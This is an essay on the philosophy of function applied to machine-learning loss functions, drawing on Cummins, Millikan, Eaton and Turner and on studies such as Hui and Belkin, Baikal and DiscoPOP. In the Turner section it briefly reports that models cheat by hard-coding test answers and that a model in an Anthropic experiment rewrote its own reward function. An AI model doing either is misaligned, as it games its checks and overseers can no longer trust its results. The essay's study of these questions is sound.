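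Eaton's examples are more persuasive. Teflon came out of a failed attempt to make a refrigerant. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for dictation, talking books and recording the last words of the dying, and he resisted its use for music, which soon became its function. But these cases mainly count against letting the first maker's intentions settle what a thing is for. Somebody noticed what Teflon could do and decided to make more of it, and Eaton accepts that makers usually do the selecting and so tend to know what their products are for. The remaining, narrower dispute is over her claim that a thing's function comes from the performance that led people to copy it, even if they misdescribe that performance or have never thought about it.

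### Why do people copy cross-entropy?

Engineers copy cross-entropy, the general form of the logistic loss. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, note that popular textbooks discuss no other loss for training neural classifiers, and that widely used packages for text, speech and images make it the default. They add that the reasons for its prevalence are "not entirely clear".

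One natural explanation is that cross-entropy produces more accurate classifiers than the alternatives. Hui and Belkin tested this by comparing it with squared error on 28 tasks in language, speech recognition and vision, using ten kinds of network and averaging over five random starting points. They kept the published settings, which other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy, and changed only what squared error seemed to need. For squared error, they adjusted the size of the training steps, removed the final layer that converts scores into probabilities, and rescaled the loss when there were 42 or more possible answers.

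The square loss did as well or better on 22 of the 28 tasks. A few of the results show the range:

| Task and network | Measure | Square loss | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting paraphrases, BERT | Accuracy | 83.8% | 82.1% |
| Spotting paraphrases, LSTM+CNN | Accuracy | 73.2% | 69.4% |
| Transcribing audiobooks, VGG+BLSTM | Character errors | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Labelling photographs, ResNet-50 | Accuracy | 76.2% | 76.1% |
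| Labelling photographs, EfficientNet | Accuracy | 74.6% | 77.0% |

Five of the 22 are ties to one decimal place, and many of the other gaps are small. When Hui and Belkin limited the square loss to the number of passes through the data that cross-entropy had needed, it still did at least as well on 11 of the 14 language tasks. These results make it hard to believe that engineers use cross-entropy today because it is clearly more accurate, though they do not show that the square loss is much better.

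Hui and Belkin's results are weaker evidence of why engineers adopted cross-entropy. As described earlier, Grosse objected to squared error because it has almost no slope on the worst mistakes when the scores have first gone through the logistic function. Hui and Belkin removed the equivalent step. Someone who compared the losses with that step in place could well have found that cross-entropy trained better and chosen it for that reason. On an etiological theory, the loss's function depends on the effect that explained the choice, which may have been an advantage over a poor version of squared error.

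It also doesn't require cross-entropy to be the best loss, just as it doesn't require hearts to be the best possible pumps. If networks trained on cross-entropy had classified badly, textbook authors would presumably have stopped recommending it. On that assumption, cross-entropy was copied partly because it leads training to accurate classifiers, so doing that is one of its functions. Ranking every pair of models correctly can't explain the copying, because cross-entropy doesn't do that, as models A and B showed.

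Another possible function of cross-entropy is to make a model's outputs usable as probabilities. Hui and Belkin agree that this has a sound basis for linear models in classical statistics, but they cite work that finds the outputs of modern networks unreliable as measures of confidence. If engineers copied the loss into neural networks because they believed it would give good probabilities, and it didn't, then the copying is explained by their belief rather than by an effect of the loss. Etiological theories have trouble with phantom functions for the same reason. People copy amulets because they believe amulets ward off the evil eye, though no amulet has ever done so.

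Capraru assigns each item a function based on its own line of descent, so different copies of the same formula can have different functions. For example, a weather service's copy of the logistic loss may come from a line of programs that people kept for their accurate probabilities, while a spam filter's copy may come from a line that people kept for its low error rate.

People may now use cross-entropy mainly because it is the default. Capraru notes that ostriches have wings partly because remote ancestors flew, yet ostrich wings are no longer for flying. Cross-entropy might likewise have lost whatever function first led people to adopt it. But Eaton's idea of a niche, the surroundings an artifact needs for people to keep reproducing it, suggests that a default can also preserve real effects. Researchers design and tune networks around cross-entropy, so it works well in those networks without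 further effort, which gives the next engineer a reason to keep it. Its present function might then be to train those particular networks well.

Hui and Belkin see a precedent in the hinge loss, which dominated when support-vector machines were popular. In 2002 Ryan Rifkin found that the square loss performed about as well on a wide range of problems. Later work has not restored the case for cross-entropy's superiority. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4 to propose losses for labelling small photographs, and report that the losses it discovered beat cross-entropy. The best three also beat it on other networks and in longer training. GPT-4 began with a modified cross-entropy, moved to a variant of squared error, and then combined the two for a further gain. According to Raymond (2025), in *Meta-Learning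 Loss Functions for Deep Neural Networks*, people usually pick a loss by rule of thumb from a modest set of handmade ones. If so, most of these alternatives never had a chance to displace cross-entropy.

### A loss bred for accuracy

When a computer selects which losses to copy, the reasons for copying are written in the program, whereas with cross-entropy we have to reconstruct them. For example, Gonzalez and Miikkulainen (2019), in *Improved Training Speed, Accuracy, and Data Utilization Through Loss Function Optimization*, bred losses with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution.

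Each formula was a tree built from arithmetic operations, logarithms, squares, square roots, the numbers 1 and −1, the correct label and the model's prediction. The first 80 trees were random. For each one, the program trained a network on images of handwritten digits for 2,000 steps and measured the network's accuracy on images not used in training. Trees with higher scores were more likely to be used to make the next generation, in which the program swapped branches between trees and made occasional random changes. The program also copied the six best trees unchanged from each generation to the next.

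The most notable result was a loss they named Baikal because its graph resembles the bed of the lake. In full training runs of 20,000 steps, networks trained on it averaged 99.33% accuracy on test images, compared with 98.99% for cross-entropy. A second search, which adjusted only the formula's coefficients, raised the average to 99.47%. Baikal also beat cross-entropy on a harder set of colour photographs that had not been used to select it.

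Its formula is very odd. With two possible answers, if the right one is "yes" and the model gives it probability $y$, the loss is proportional to

$$-\ln y + \frac{1}{y} - \ln(1-y).$$

The last term grows without limit as $y$ approaches 1, so the loss penalizes a model for being nearly certain of the right answer. Setting the slope to zero gives $y^2 = 1 - y^2$, so the minimum is at $y = 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71.

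| Probability given to the right answer | Cross-entropy | Baikal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (wrong) | 1.20 | 4.89 |
| 0.50 (undecided) | 0.69 | 3.39 |
| 0.71 (right) | 0.34 | 2.99 |
| 0.99 (right and confident) | 0.01 | 5.63 |

Baikal gives a confident right answer a higher loss than a wrong one. A person trying to write a stand-in for the error rate would probably have rejected the formula. The program kept it because selection depended only on the trained network's accuracy, not on the formula's values for particular answers.

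On a selected-effects theory, Baikal's function is to lead a network to high accuracy on new images within 2,000 steps. The time limit is part of the function because Gonzalez and Miikkulainen cut training short partly to encourage losses that make learning faster. They also intended this result, so an intentional theorist can agree about the function, although nobody intended the term $1/y$ or the minimum at 0.71.

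Gonzalez and Miikkulainen later worked out that the formula probably succeeds because it stops the network from becoming overconfident, so that the network fits the peculiarities of its training images less closely. If they are right, this effect helped Baikal to survive before anyone knew about it, like the unnoticed resistance of the spam filters. An etiological theorist can then count the effect as a function from the start, though it is a further question whether selection was for the effect itself or only for the accuracy it produced. For an intentional theorist, it becomes a function only after the analysis, once someone relies on the effect.

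Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes an evolutionary search in which the researchers seeded a population of about 300 reinforcement learning losses with human designs instead of starting only from random formulas. Good candidates appeared after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations. The evolved losses have ancestors that already had functions, unlike Baikal, whose earliest ancestors were random strings of symbols that nobody had used.

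### A loss that a language model proposed

Lu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write losses for teaching language models which answers people prefer. The training data are pairs of answers to the same request, each labelled with the one a person preferred. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), applies the logistic loss to a margin $m$ that measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The margin starts at zero.

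GPT-4 supplied the variation by writing code for about 100 replacement losses. The researchers trained a language model with each one and scored the model out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions on which GPT-4 grades the answers. They then showed GPT-4 the scores and asked for another loss.

They named one of the products DiscoPOP. It blends the logistic loss with an exponential one:

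$$(1-s)\ln(1+e^{-m}) + s\,e^{-m}, \qquad s = \sigma(m/0.05).$$

DiscoPOP scored 7.916, above DPO's 7.888 but below five other new losses. The highest-scoring loss reached 7.978 but fell slightly below DPO in a different test of conversation. Lu and colleagues chose DiscoPOP for its consistent results on tasks outside the search and for its "unconventional properties". Answers from the model trained with DiscoPOP beat GPT-4's in 13.2% of comparisons, against 11.2% for DPO, with a standard error of about one percentage point on each figure. On summarization, DiscoPOP came slightly behind the best losses.

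One of the unconventional properties appears at the start of training. The loss is 0.847 at a margin of 0, 0.875 at 0.05 and 0.808 at −0.05, so a small step that lowers the loss on a single pair moves the model towards the answer that people rejected. This would look like a bug if the loss had not scored well. Lu and colleagues suggest that it may help by adding randomness or by changing the order in which the model learns, but they do not know whether it does.

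DiscoPOP's selection criterion is harder to identify than Baikal's, because a program did only part of the selecting. DiscoPOP made the shortlist because of its MT-Bench scores, but it was named, rather than a higher-scoring loss, because of its results on other evaluations and its strangeness. The formula interests researchers, and this effect helped cause it to be copied, much as basset hounds' ears stay long because people find them cute. Eaton allows aesthetic functions, so she could accept that interesting researchers is one of DiscoPOP's functions. That seems a slightly silly function for a loss, and it suggests that an etiological theorist should specify which kinds of success count.

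DiscoPOP has since been copied into a widely used training library from Hugging Face. The library's manual, *DPO Trainer*, lists it among more than a dozen losses that an engineer can select by name, with the logistic loss as the default. According to the manual, DiscoPOP outperformed other losses on three tasks, including summarization, but Lu and colleagues had found it slightly behind on summarization. An engineer who picks it for summarization on the manual's recommendation is therefore relying partly on a result that the loss did not achieve.

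The conditions of the search also matter. Lu and colleagues kept the setting that scales the margin at 0.05 throughout the search. When they later set it to 0.01 or less, or to 2.5 or more, training with DiscoPOP had difficulty converging. They think this is because the search never tried other values. In Eaton's terms, the loss was outside its niche in those runs.

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) describes choosing a loss by its results in simulated robot control and then using it to train language models. The selection gave that loss the function of training robot controllers. By Eaton's reasoning, it gains a function in training language models only when people keep it because it works there.

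### A learned loss in reinforcement learning

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind had a computer discover a complete rule for reinforcement learning. They report that the rule, learned only in toy environments, also worked to a useful degree on Atari video games. A much larger successor appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Its loss is the output of a neural network, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) call the meta-network in *disco rl*, rather than a formula that someone could write on one line.

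The meta-network starts with random parameters, so at first agents learn nothing useful from it. Many agents, each in its own environment, learn from the same meta-network. The researchers estimate how well the agents perform, calculate how to change the meta-network's parameters so that agents would perform better, make the change, and repeat. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same procedure, puts the version discovered on 57 Atari games at about 34.2 billion steps of play.

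That version then trained new agents well in environments that had not been used to discover it. A later version, Disco103, was discovered in a wider range of environments. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports that Disco103 can match or surpass human-designed objectives across several families of games.

This history fits Wright's formula better than it fits a selected-effects theory. The meta-network has its present parameters because changes in that direction improved the agents' performance. But the process changed one meta-network repeatedly, and there were no rival meta-networks to leave more or fewer copies. Theorists who insist on competing variants would say that this is not selection. Whether it counts as selection matters for any system that gradient descent produces.

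Researchers began copying Disco103 after its discovery, when Oh and colleagues released its code and parameters. Other researchers now run it, including with agents whose teammates are learning at the same time. They choose it because it trained earlier agents well, so the released copies have a more ordinary history of selection and copying.

The meta-network also makes agents produce predictions that the designers gave no meaning. Oh and colleagues found that some of these predictions carry information about upcoming events, such as large rewards. On an intentional theory, the predictions had no specific function during the discovery, because nobody had given them one. An etiological theorist can say that anticipating large rewards was already one of their functions, if it helped agents to learn and so shaped the meta-network.

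### A loss with no ancestors

Suppose the hospital's engineer writes a loss of her own that weights each missed melanoma twenty times as heavily as a false alarm. She uses it for a single run and deletes the file. Nobody has copied this loss, so its past successes can't explain why it exists.

Vermaas and Houkes raised this kind of difficulty in 2003. Their four requirements for a theory of artifact function include separating proper functions from accidental ones and giving new kinds of artifact the right functions. They argued that theories based on copying without intentions give new kinds of artifact the wrong functions or none. Preston (2003), in *Of marigold beer*, replied that theories based on intentions without copying, including Vermaas and Houkes's own, fail to separate proper functions from accidental ones.

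Her reply has some force when applied to losses. Suppose an engineer correctly tells her colleagues that computing the loss all night will keep a cold office warm, and they do it. They have a plan and justified beliefs that it will work. If that is enough to give the loss a function, heating the office is as much its function as training classifiers. Houkes and Vermaas can answer that heating is a function only relative to that plan, and that the plan doesn't come from an acknowledged designer. Preston would instead appeal to what people generally reproduce losses for.

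She doubts that any theory can meet all four, and recommends giving up the fourth to preserve the social side of artifact function. On that view, the hospital's loss has a use but no proper function. This is hard to accept if the engineer mistypes the weight as 0.2 instead of 20, because the loss would then seem to have malfunctioned, or at least to be defective, on its first and only run.

The hospital's loss is cross-entropy with a weight of 20, and the weight is the only part the engineer added. Cross-entropy has many predecessors, so one could reply that the loss is not really new. Eaton says that even the most novel inventions modify existing things, and Edison built on earlier sound recorders. But the inherited part of the loss does not explain what the weight is for.

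If she tried weights of 5, 10 and 20 and kept the one whose model missed the fewest melanomas, there was selection without copying. The philosopher Justin Garson allows functions to come from this kind of differential retention as well as from reproduction. His proposal, which he developed for biology, would give the weight a function after a few hours of trials. Raymond develops a method that keeps adjusting the loss while the model trains, so some losses acquire a history within a single run. Neither case covers an engineer who sets the weight to 20 because a doctor told her to and never tries another value.

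Millikan's more general answer is her notion of derived functions. A chameleon on an unusual surface may take on a pattern no chameleon has ever had. The pattern is still for concealment, because the mechanism that produced it evolved to match skin to surroundings. People's ability to form plans and carry them out also has a history of success. The hospital's loss can therefore derive its function from the engineer's plan to miss fewer melanomas, even if it has no ancestors. With this addition, the etiological theory gives the loss the function one would expect, but it does so through the engineer's intention.

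## What does a loss do inside the training system?

The hospital engineer's loss has no ancestors, and its function seems to come from her plan. But someone who knew nothing about the plan could still read her training program and work out what the loss does in it. The system theory starts from this kind of investigation. *Functional Analysis* (Cummins 1975) is the best-known statement of the theory.

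We often explain how a complicated system does something by breaking the job into simpler jobs and showing how the parts do them in an organized way. Cummins's example is an assembly line, which can make its product because each worker or machine completes one task at the right point. A worker can do many things, but his function on the line is whatever we cite to explain how the line makes the product.

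Stated more carefully, a part $x$ of a system has the function of doing $F$, relative to an explanation of how the system can do $G$, just in case

- $x$ is able to do $F$ in that system, and
- the explanation appropriately and adequately accounts for the system's ability to do $G$, partly by citing $x$'s ability to do $F$.

In the usual explanation of how the circulatory system moves food and oxygen, the heart's function is to pump. Cummins adds that if a psychologist explained some mental ability by citing the sound of the heartbeat, calling the heart a noise-maker would not sound odd.

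Cummins denies that a thing's function explains why it is there, except in the case of artifacts. We can explain why a sundial has an upright piece by saying that it casts a shadow, because someone put it there for that reason. But he argues that even then the cause was the designer's belief that the piece would cast a shadow, not the fact that it does. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins about the main purpose of functional analysis but objects that he goes too far in denying that a structure's function can play a part in its history. Losses support this objection. The search program kept Baikal because networks trained on it were accurate, and this did not require anyone to have a prior belief about the formula.

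### One step of training

Cummins wants the parts to be organized in a way that one could write as a program or a flow chart, and a training run is already a program. For example, suppose a spam filter has one feature $x$, the number of times "prize" occurs in an email. Its score is $z = wx + b$, and currently $w = 0.5$ and $b = -1$. One step of training goes as follows.

1. The program fetches a batch of labelled emails. Here there are two, a spam email that contains "prize" once and an ordinary email that doesn't contain it.
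2. The model computes their scores, −0.5 and −1, and the logistic function turns these into probabilities of spam, 0.378 and 0.269. Both scores are below zero, so the filter lets both emails through and is wrong about the spam.
3. The loss code computes the cross-entropy for each email, 0.974 and 0.313, and averages them to get 0.644.
4. The program calculates the gradient. For cross-entropy, the slope of an email's loss with respect to its score is the probability of spam minus the right answer (1 for spam, 0 otherwise), which gives −0.622 and 0.269. Multiplying each slope by the email's $x$ and averaging gives −0.311 for $w$. Averaging the slopes themselves gives −0.177 for $b$.
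5. The update rule moves each parameter in the opposite direction to its slope. With a step size of 1, $w$ becomes 0.811 and $b$ becomes −0.823.

The average loss on the two emails is now 0.532. The spam email's score has risen to −0.012, so the filter still fails to mark it as spam, and the error rate on the batch is still 50%. A second step raises the score to 0.338, and the filter now classifies both emails correctly.

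Each part of the training run helps turn labelled emails into a working filter. The model turns words into scores. The loss turns a score and a label into a slope, which determines the direction in which that score should move and how strongly. The update rule then turns gradients into new parameters.

Only these slopes reach the parameters. If the engineer adds 100 to the loss, step 3 gives 100.644 instead of 0.644, but every slope stays the same and so does the resulting filter. She could even delete step 3, because step 4 uses only the probabilities and the labels. Doubling the loss does double the gradient, but this has the same effect as doubling the step size. (With Adam, a popular update rule that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, it has almost no effect.)

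The value of the loss can still matter in a larger system. Engineers watch it to see whether a run is going well, and some programs stop training when the loss on fresh data stops falling. A team might also train several filters and keep the one with the lowest loss. Relative to an explanation of how the team picks a filter, one of the loss's functions is to supply a number for comparing filters. Adding 100 to every filter's loss still wouldn't change the team's choice. It would matter only for a rule with a fixed threshold, such as "stop when the loss is below 0.1".

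So under the system theory, what a loss is for depends on the system and on which of its abilities someone wants to explain.

### Shaping a model or stating a goal

The AI researcher Alex Turner has defended a similar picture of training since 2022, mainly in writing about reward, the score that guides reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it puts trash in a can. Turner thinks the reward strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those that recognize trash and move the arm. In his view, the reward does not state a goal, and the robot may learn to care about trash and not about reward. He suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", and he thinks a similar lesson applies to losses.

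Turner argues that selecting for systems that get a lot of reward can't single out systems that want reward. If the robot gets its reward at a certain place, and the only red object in the room is also there, training selects for going to red objects just as strongly as for wanting reward.

Turner distinguishes four ways in which people use "loss function":

- the computations that physically take place during training,
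- the mathematical idealization of those computations,
- something that encodes, represents or is "aligned with" a goal, and
- something that a trained system cares about keeping low.

Turner would keep the physical and mathematical usages of "loss". He wants people who say that a system cares about its loss to specify what they mean, since it might care about a number in a computer's memory or about predicting well. He would stop calling losses "aligned" with goals. He doesn't know what to expect from a loss that is said to be perfectly aligned with writing good novels, because this could mean that a system can get a low loss only by writing a good novel, that good novels minimize the loss in some idealized problem, or that training on the loss in a particular setup produces a model that writes good novels. He would rather people describe how they want the trained system to think and act,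 then explain why training on a particular loss should bring that about.

Treating this as a system theory of function is an interpretation, since Turner is trying to predict how AI systems will behave and doesn't offer a theory of artifacts. But he does describe reinforcement as reward's "mechanistic function", and his account, like the analysis of the spam filter, starts with what the signal changes and treats the designer's purpose as a separate matter. He also writes of reward's "proper role", which Cummins's definition can't support, because a part can contribute to a system's abilities without being supposed to do anything.

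The strongest reply is that researchers choose losses and rewards to express what they want. Cortes and Vapnik began with a count of errors and looked for the closest quantity they could minimize. Their choice explains why the sum of slacks is in their optimization problem, much as a designer's reason explains why a sundial has an upright piece. Turner could accept this, because his account concerns what the loss does once it is there, not why it is there. The distinction matters when an engineer has to predict the result of training, because she needs to know the slopes, the data and the model, and knowing what she hoped for doesn't help.

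A related reply is that "aligned" can have an exact meaning. When theorists call the logistic loss consistent with the error rate, they mean that, in a stated idealization, minimizing the loss also minimizes the error rate. This is one of the three things Turner thinks a claim about novels might mean. His complaint therefore applies to people who don't specify which sense they mean, and it isn't a reason to think that no loss has a definite relation to a goal. A proof of consistency doesn't establish what an actual training run will produce, though, which is what he cares about most.

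Training as a whole lowers the loss, whatever the trained model's goals. The spam filter doesn't represent cross-entropy, but the program that trains it reliably reduces cross-entropy. Turner's argument concerns the motives of trained systems, so it doesn't rule out that a training run is directed at lowering the loss.

Turner still holds that reward is not by definition what a trained system pursues, and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. But he now thinks it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system could come to pursue reward itself. One of his earlier arguments was that a system early in reinforcement learning wouldn't yet have a concept of reward, so training couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. He has withdrawn this argument because language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning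 begins.

He doesn't think that the frequent cheating by recent models refutes him. A model that hard-codes the answers to a programmer's tests has found an unintended way to do the task, which is different from valuing the reward signal. He cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function, which the model did in well under 1% of trials. He also admits that nobody can reliably test which motive caused a given action. If a model did act for the sake of reward, explaining its behaviour would require citing its beliefs about reward as well as the updates. Reward would then have a role in the system that cross-entropy doesn't have in a spam filter.

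### A loss that nobody wrote down

So far the programmer has written the loss into the program. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in 1996, is a harder case. It combines many simple classifiers, such as small decision trees, into one accurate classifier:

1. Give every training example the same weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
2. Fit a simple classifier to the weighted examples, and let $e$ be the total weight of those it gets wrong.
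3. Give this classifier a vote of $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$. Multiply the weight of each example it got wrong by $\frac{1-e}{e}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and classify new examples by the weighted vote.

Suppose there are ten emails, each with a weight of 0.1, and the first simple classifier gets three wrong. Then $e$ is 0.3, the classifier's vote is 0.847, and the weights of the three emails grow by a factor of 2.33. After rescaling, each of the three has a weight of 0.167 and each of the others 0.071. Those three now have exactly half the total weight, so the first classifier would do no better than a coin toss on the reweighted emails, and the next one has to learn something the first did not.

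The procedure never computes a surrogate loss. People explained its success by the idea of a weighted committee until, as Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive Logistic Regression*, showed, one could derive the same steps by trying to minimize the average of

$$e^{-m},$$

where $m$ is an example's margin under the combined vote, with all the votes halved. (The $e$ in this formula is the constant 2.718, not the error.) They credit Leo Breiman, and Schapire with Yoram Singer, with parts of the derivation.

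In the example, all margins start at zero, so the average exponential loss is 1. After one round, seven emails have margins of 0.424 and three have margins of −0.424, and the average is 0.917. No other vote for that classifier would have lowered the average as much. An email's weight is proportional to $e^{-m}$, the size of the loss's slope at that email's margin $m$, so AdaBoost's reweighting does the same job as the slopes in the spam filter's training step.

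This derivation let Friedman and colleagues relate AdaBoost to logistic regression, a standard statistical method, because the scores that minimize the exponential loss correspond to the true probabilities. It also led them to LogitBoost, a new procedure that works directly on the logistic loss.

In *Evidence Contrary to the Statistical View of Boosting*, Mease and Wyner (2008) doubted that lowering the exponential loss explains why AdaBoost classifies new examples well. In their main simulation, they trained AdaBoost for 1,000 rounds, using trees with eight leaves, on 200 examples. Each example had 20 features, only five of which affected the label, and each label had a 10% chance of being wrong. In the run they plotted, the exponential loss on fresh examples rose throughout, so stopping when it began to rise would have meant stopping after one round. Yet the error rate on fresh examples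 was lowest after all 1,000 rounds, when it averaged 24.6% over 100 repetitions.

The two measures can diverge like this because AdaBoost keeps increasing the size of its scores. The error rate depends only on a score's sign, but the exponential loss also depends on its size, so a single mistake with a margin of −10 has a loss of about 22,000. After ten rounds, almost all the probabilities calculated from the scores were above 0.99 or below 0.01, although the true probabilities were all 0.9 or 0.1.

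Mease and Wyner also tested advice drawn from the loss-based view. Researchers had expected LogitBoost to do better than AdaBoost on noisy data because the logistic loss penalizes large mistakes less severely. In this simulation, LogitBoost did worse in 96 of 100 repetitions, and its average error rate was 3.1 percentage points higher. LogitBoost also takes its steps differently, so the loss may not be the only reason. Shrinking each vote to a tenth of its size, which many statisticians recommended for accuracy, made the results worse in 95 of 100 repetitions.

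None of this contradicts the derivation, which concerns how the procedure chooses its votes. Mease and Wyner don't call the statistical view wrong, but they think its picture of AdaBoost as an optimizer leaves out what protects it from fitting noise. They suspect this protection comes from a kind of averaging that depends on AdaBoost optimizing rather badly. Bickel and Ritov (2008) subtitled their reply, *Response to Mease and Wyner*, "And Yet It Overfits", and Mease and Wyner's simulations don't show that AdaBoost is immune to overfitting. In the same experiment, it overfitted early when it used the smallest possible trees.

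AdaBoost's designers never put the exponential loss there, so on a simple intentional theory it couldn't have been AdaBoost's loss until somebody adopted it for that purpose. The system theory doesn't require anyone to have adopted it. The spam filter's program would still work if the engineer deleted the line that computes cross-entropy and kept the slopes. A stranger who examined the shortened program would have to work out which quantity its rule for changing the classifier lowers, as Friedman and colleagues did for AdaBoost. If cross-entropy is the loss of the shortened program, it is hard to see why the exponential loss shouldn't be AdaBoost's.

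AdaBoost's steps are consistent with more than one loss. The logarithm of the average exponential loss falls whenever the average does, and the same votes minimize both. The sizes of the logarithm's slopes equal AdaBoost's rescaled weights, whereas those of the exponential loss are only proportional to them. Nothing in the procedure makes one of these the real loss and the other merely a description. With cross-entropy, the engineer's derivation at least settles which formula she started from.

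Cummins's definition also applies to parts of a system, and the reweighting rule is a part of AdaBoost but the exponential loss isn't. It seems best to say that the rule has a function, which the exponential loss helps us describe. How good the description is depends on the ability we want to explain. The exponential loss accounts well for AdaBoost's ability to fit its training examples. If Mease and Wyner are right, it doesn't adequately account for the low error rate on new examples, so it fails Cummins's condition for that ability.

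### Too many functions

Millikan objects that, on Cummins's definition, rain clouds have the function of watering crops, because rain helps to explain how crops grow. Similarly, computing a loss warms the processor, which helps to explain how a row of computers can heat an office, so by the same definition heating the office seems to be a function of the loss.

Cummins considers a case in which every part of the circulatory system makes a sound, and the sounds combine into a throbbing noise whose tempo the heart sets. He doesn't want to conclude that the heart's function is to set that tempo. He argues that functional analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' abilities are much simpler than the system's and different in kind, so that the organization of the parts explains most of what the system can do. A noise made of smaller noises hardly needs such an analysis. He admits that this is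 a matter of degree, which he calls "philosophically disappointing".

The reply handles the office example fairly well, since the computers' heat is just the sum of the heat from their parts, but it doesn't handle overconfidence. Training on cross-entropy keeps raising scores after every training answer is right, which helps explain how a run can produce a model that is almost certain of its wrong answers. The parts still do simple arithmetic, and their organization is as complex as in the explanation of the model's accuracy, because it is the same organization. By Cummins's standards, making models overconfident is therefore as good a candidate for the function of cross-entropy as making them accurate.

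*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* (Conley, 2023) describes several ways to respond. One can accept all the extra functions and say that most of them interest nobody, as Marcel Weber does, but researchers who study overconfidence are interested in this one. Boorse counts only contributions to a system's goals, in a technical sense of "goal" borrowed from the study of self-regulating machines. If a goal is a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points, then the goal of a training run seems to be a low training loss, and a low error rate only to the extent that it accompanies a low loss. Finally, one can require that somebody designed the part for its contribution, or that selection favoured it. This would exclude overconfidence in most cases, but it borrows from the intentional or etiological theory.

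### Parts that can't do their job

Cummins's definition has the opposite problem with broken things, because a part must be able to do $F$ to have the function of doing $F$. This is sensible for the engineer who replaces her loss with the constant 7, since the constant supplies no slope and so has no function in training. But it also seems to imply that a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, and so isn't malfunctioning. Cummins allows people to say that a device that can't prevent accidents has the function of preventing them, if they mean that somebody intended it to do so. He leaves such intentions out of his theory, partly because the real functions of something like a complex computer may differ from the intended ones.

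Koslicki and Massin (2025), in *Artifact-Functions*, distinguish what makes something an artifact from what makes it an artifact of a particular kind. They accept that being an artifact requires intentions, but they deny that intentions make it a screwdriver or an amulet. Their counterexamples are "faith-based artifacts", and they argue that an approach based on artifacts' capacities can accommodate them. Under this approach, the constant 7 would be an artifact, since the engineer made it on purpose, but it would not be a loss for reducing mistakes. Rain clouds would not be artifacts, since nobody made them.

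However, an artifact's capacities alone don't settle its function. Koslicki points out in *Artifact Kinds, Functions, and Capacities* that a broken can-opener is still a can-opener, and still for opening cans, though it can't open any. An anvil can hold a door open, but that doesn't make it a kind of doorstop. Likewise, the naive code for the logistic loss is still code for that loss, even though it returns infinity at a margin of −1,000. Running loss code may warm an office, but that doesn't make the code a kind of heater.

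Conley thinks that Cummins's definition can handle the broken can-opener, because "able" is incomplete until we specify the conditions. A failing heart can't pump efficiently as things are, but it may be able to with medication or surgery. It therefore has an ability to pump efficiently, and how well the whole circulation works depends on that ability. The heart is dysfunctional because it needs more help than some standard set of conditions provides. Similarly, the naive loss code can supply usable slopes in ordinary double-precision arithmetic, but only if no margin falls below about −700, a condition that well-written code doesn't need.

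Conley deliberately leaves open whether the standard conditions come from statistics, a history of selection or a designer's intentions. For the naive code, a record of the margins that occur in ordinary training runs might be enough to establish them. Such a record wouldn't reveal the mistake if the engineer typed a weight of 0.2 instead of 20 in the hospital's loss. That code runs correctly under ordinary conditions and supplies exactly the slopes that its formula implies, which train the classifier to treat a missed melanoma as less serious than a false alarm. Nothing inside the training system is malfunctioning, so the mistake can be found only by looking at the engineer's plan.

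## Is a surrogate's function to track the target or to make training work?

The hospital loss with the mistyped weight has usable slopes, but they lead to the wrong classifier. A spam filter's error rate is exactly what the engineer cares about, but gradient descent can't use it. A good surrogate avoids both faults, so someone who picks one usually gets both agreement with the target and easy training. That makes it hard to say which of the two the surrogate is for.

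### Three kinds of tracking

A surrogate can track its target in at least three respects:

- It *bounds* the target if a low enough surrogate value guarantees a good target value.
- It *ranks models the same way* if a model with a lower surrogate value never does worse on the target.
- It *shares its best model* with the target if whatever model minimizes the surrogate also minimizes the target.

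When training can choose any classifier, the logistic loss bounds the error rate, and the model that minimizes the loss also minimizes the error rate. But the two don't rank models the same way, as A and B showed. Baikal, the loss that a search program evolved for accuracy, is an even worse measure of individual models. With two possible answers, though, the classifier that minimizes Baikal still minimizes the error rate. If an email is more likely to be spam than not, the output that minimizes Baikal's average value is above one half.

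All three are relations between two sets of numbers, and they would hold even if no computer could find the best model. A surrogate is trainable, by contrast, if a search that follows its slope from an ordinary starting point finds a good model. Trainability therefore depends on the network, the data and the update rule as well as on the surrogate's formula.

Making training work has to mean producing models that are good by the target's standard, since gradient descent on any smooth loss will lead to some model. So someone who thinks a surrogate's function is to make training work can still care about the target. The disagreement is over whether a surrogate is supposed to agree with the target or only to lead training to models that do well on it.

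### The frog problem

A similar puzzle is well known in the philosophy of mind. A frog snaps at small dark things that move past it. Where frogs evolved, most such things were flies or other food, so the cells that detect them helped frogs to eat. But a frog will also snap at a pellet from a BB gun. The detector is in error about the pellet if its function is to detect food, but it has worked correctly if its function is to detect small dark moving things.

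The puzzle matters to philosophers because, on teleological theories, what a mental state represents depends at least partly on functions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls the difficulty the indeterminacy problem, which arises when a theory allows several contents where science and common sense allow only one. For example, a certain group of neurons might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. According to *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction*, this is probably the most prominent objection to teleological theories. A loss can raise the same problem without representing anything, because the neurons' function is already in doubt before anyone asks what they represent.

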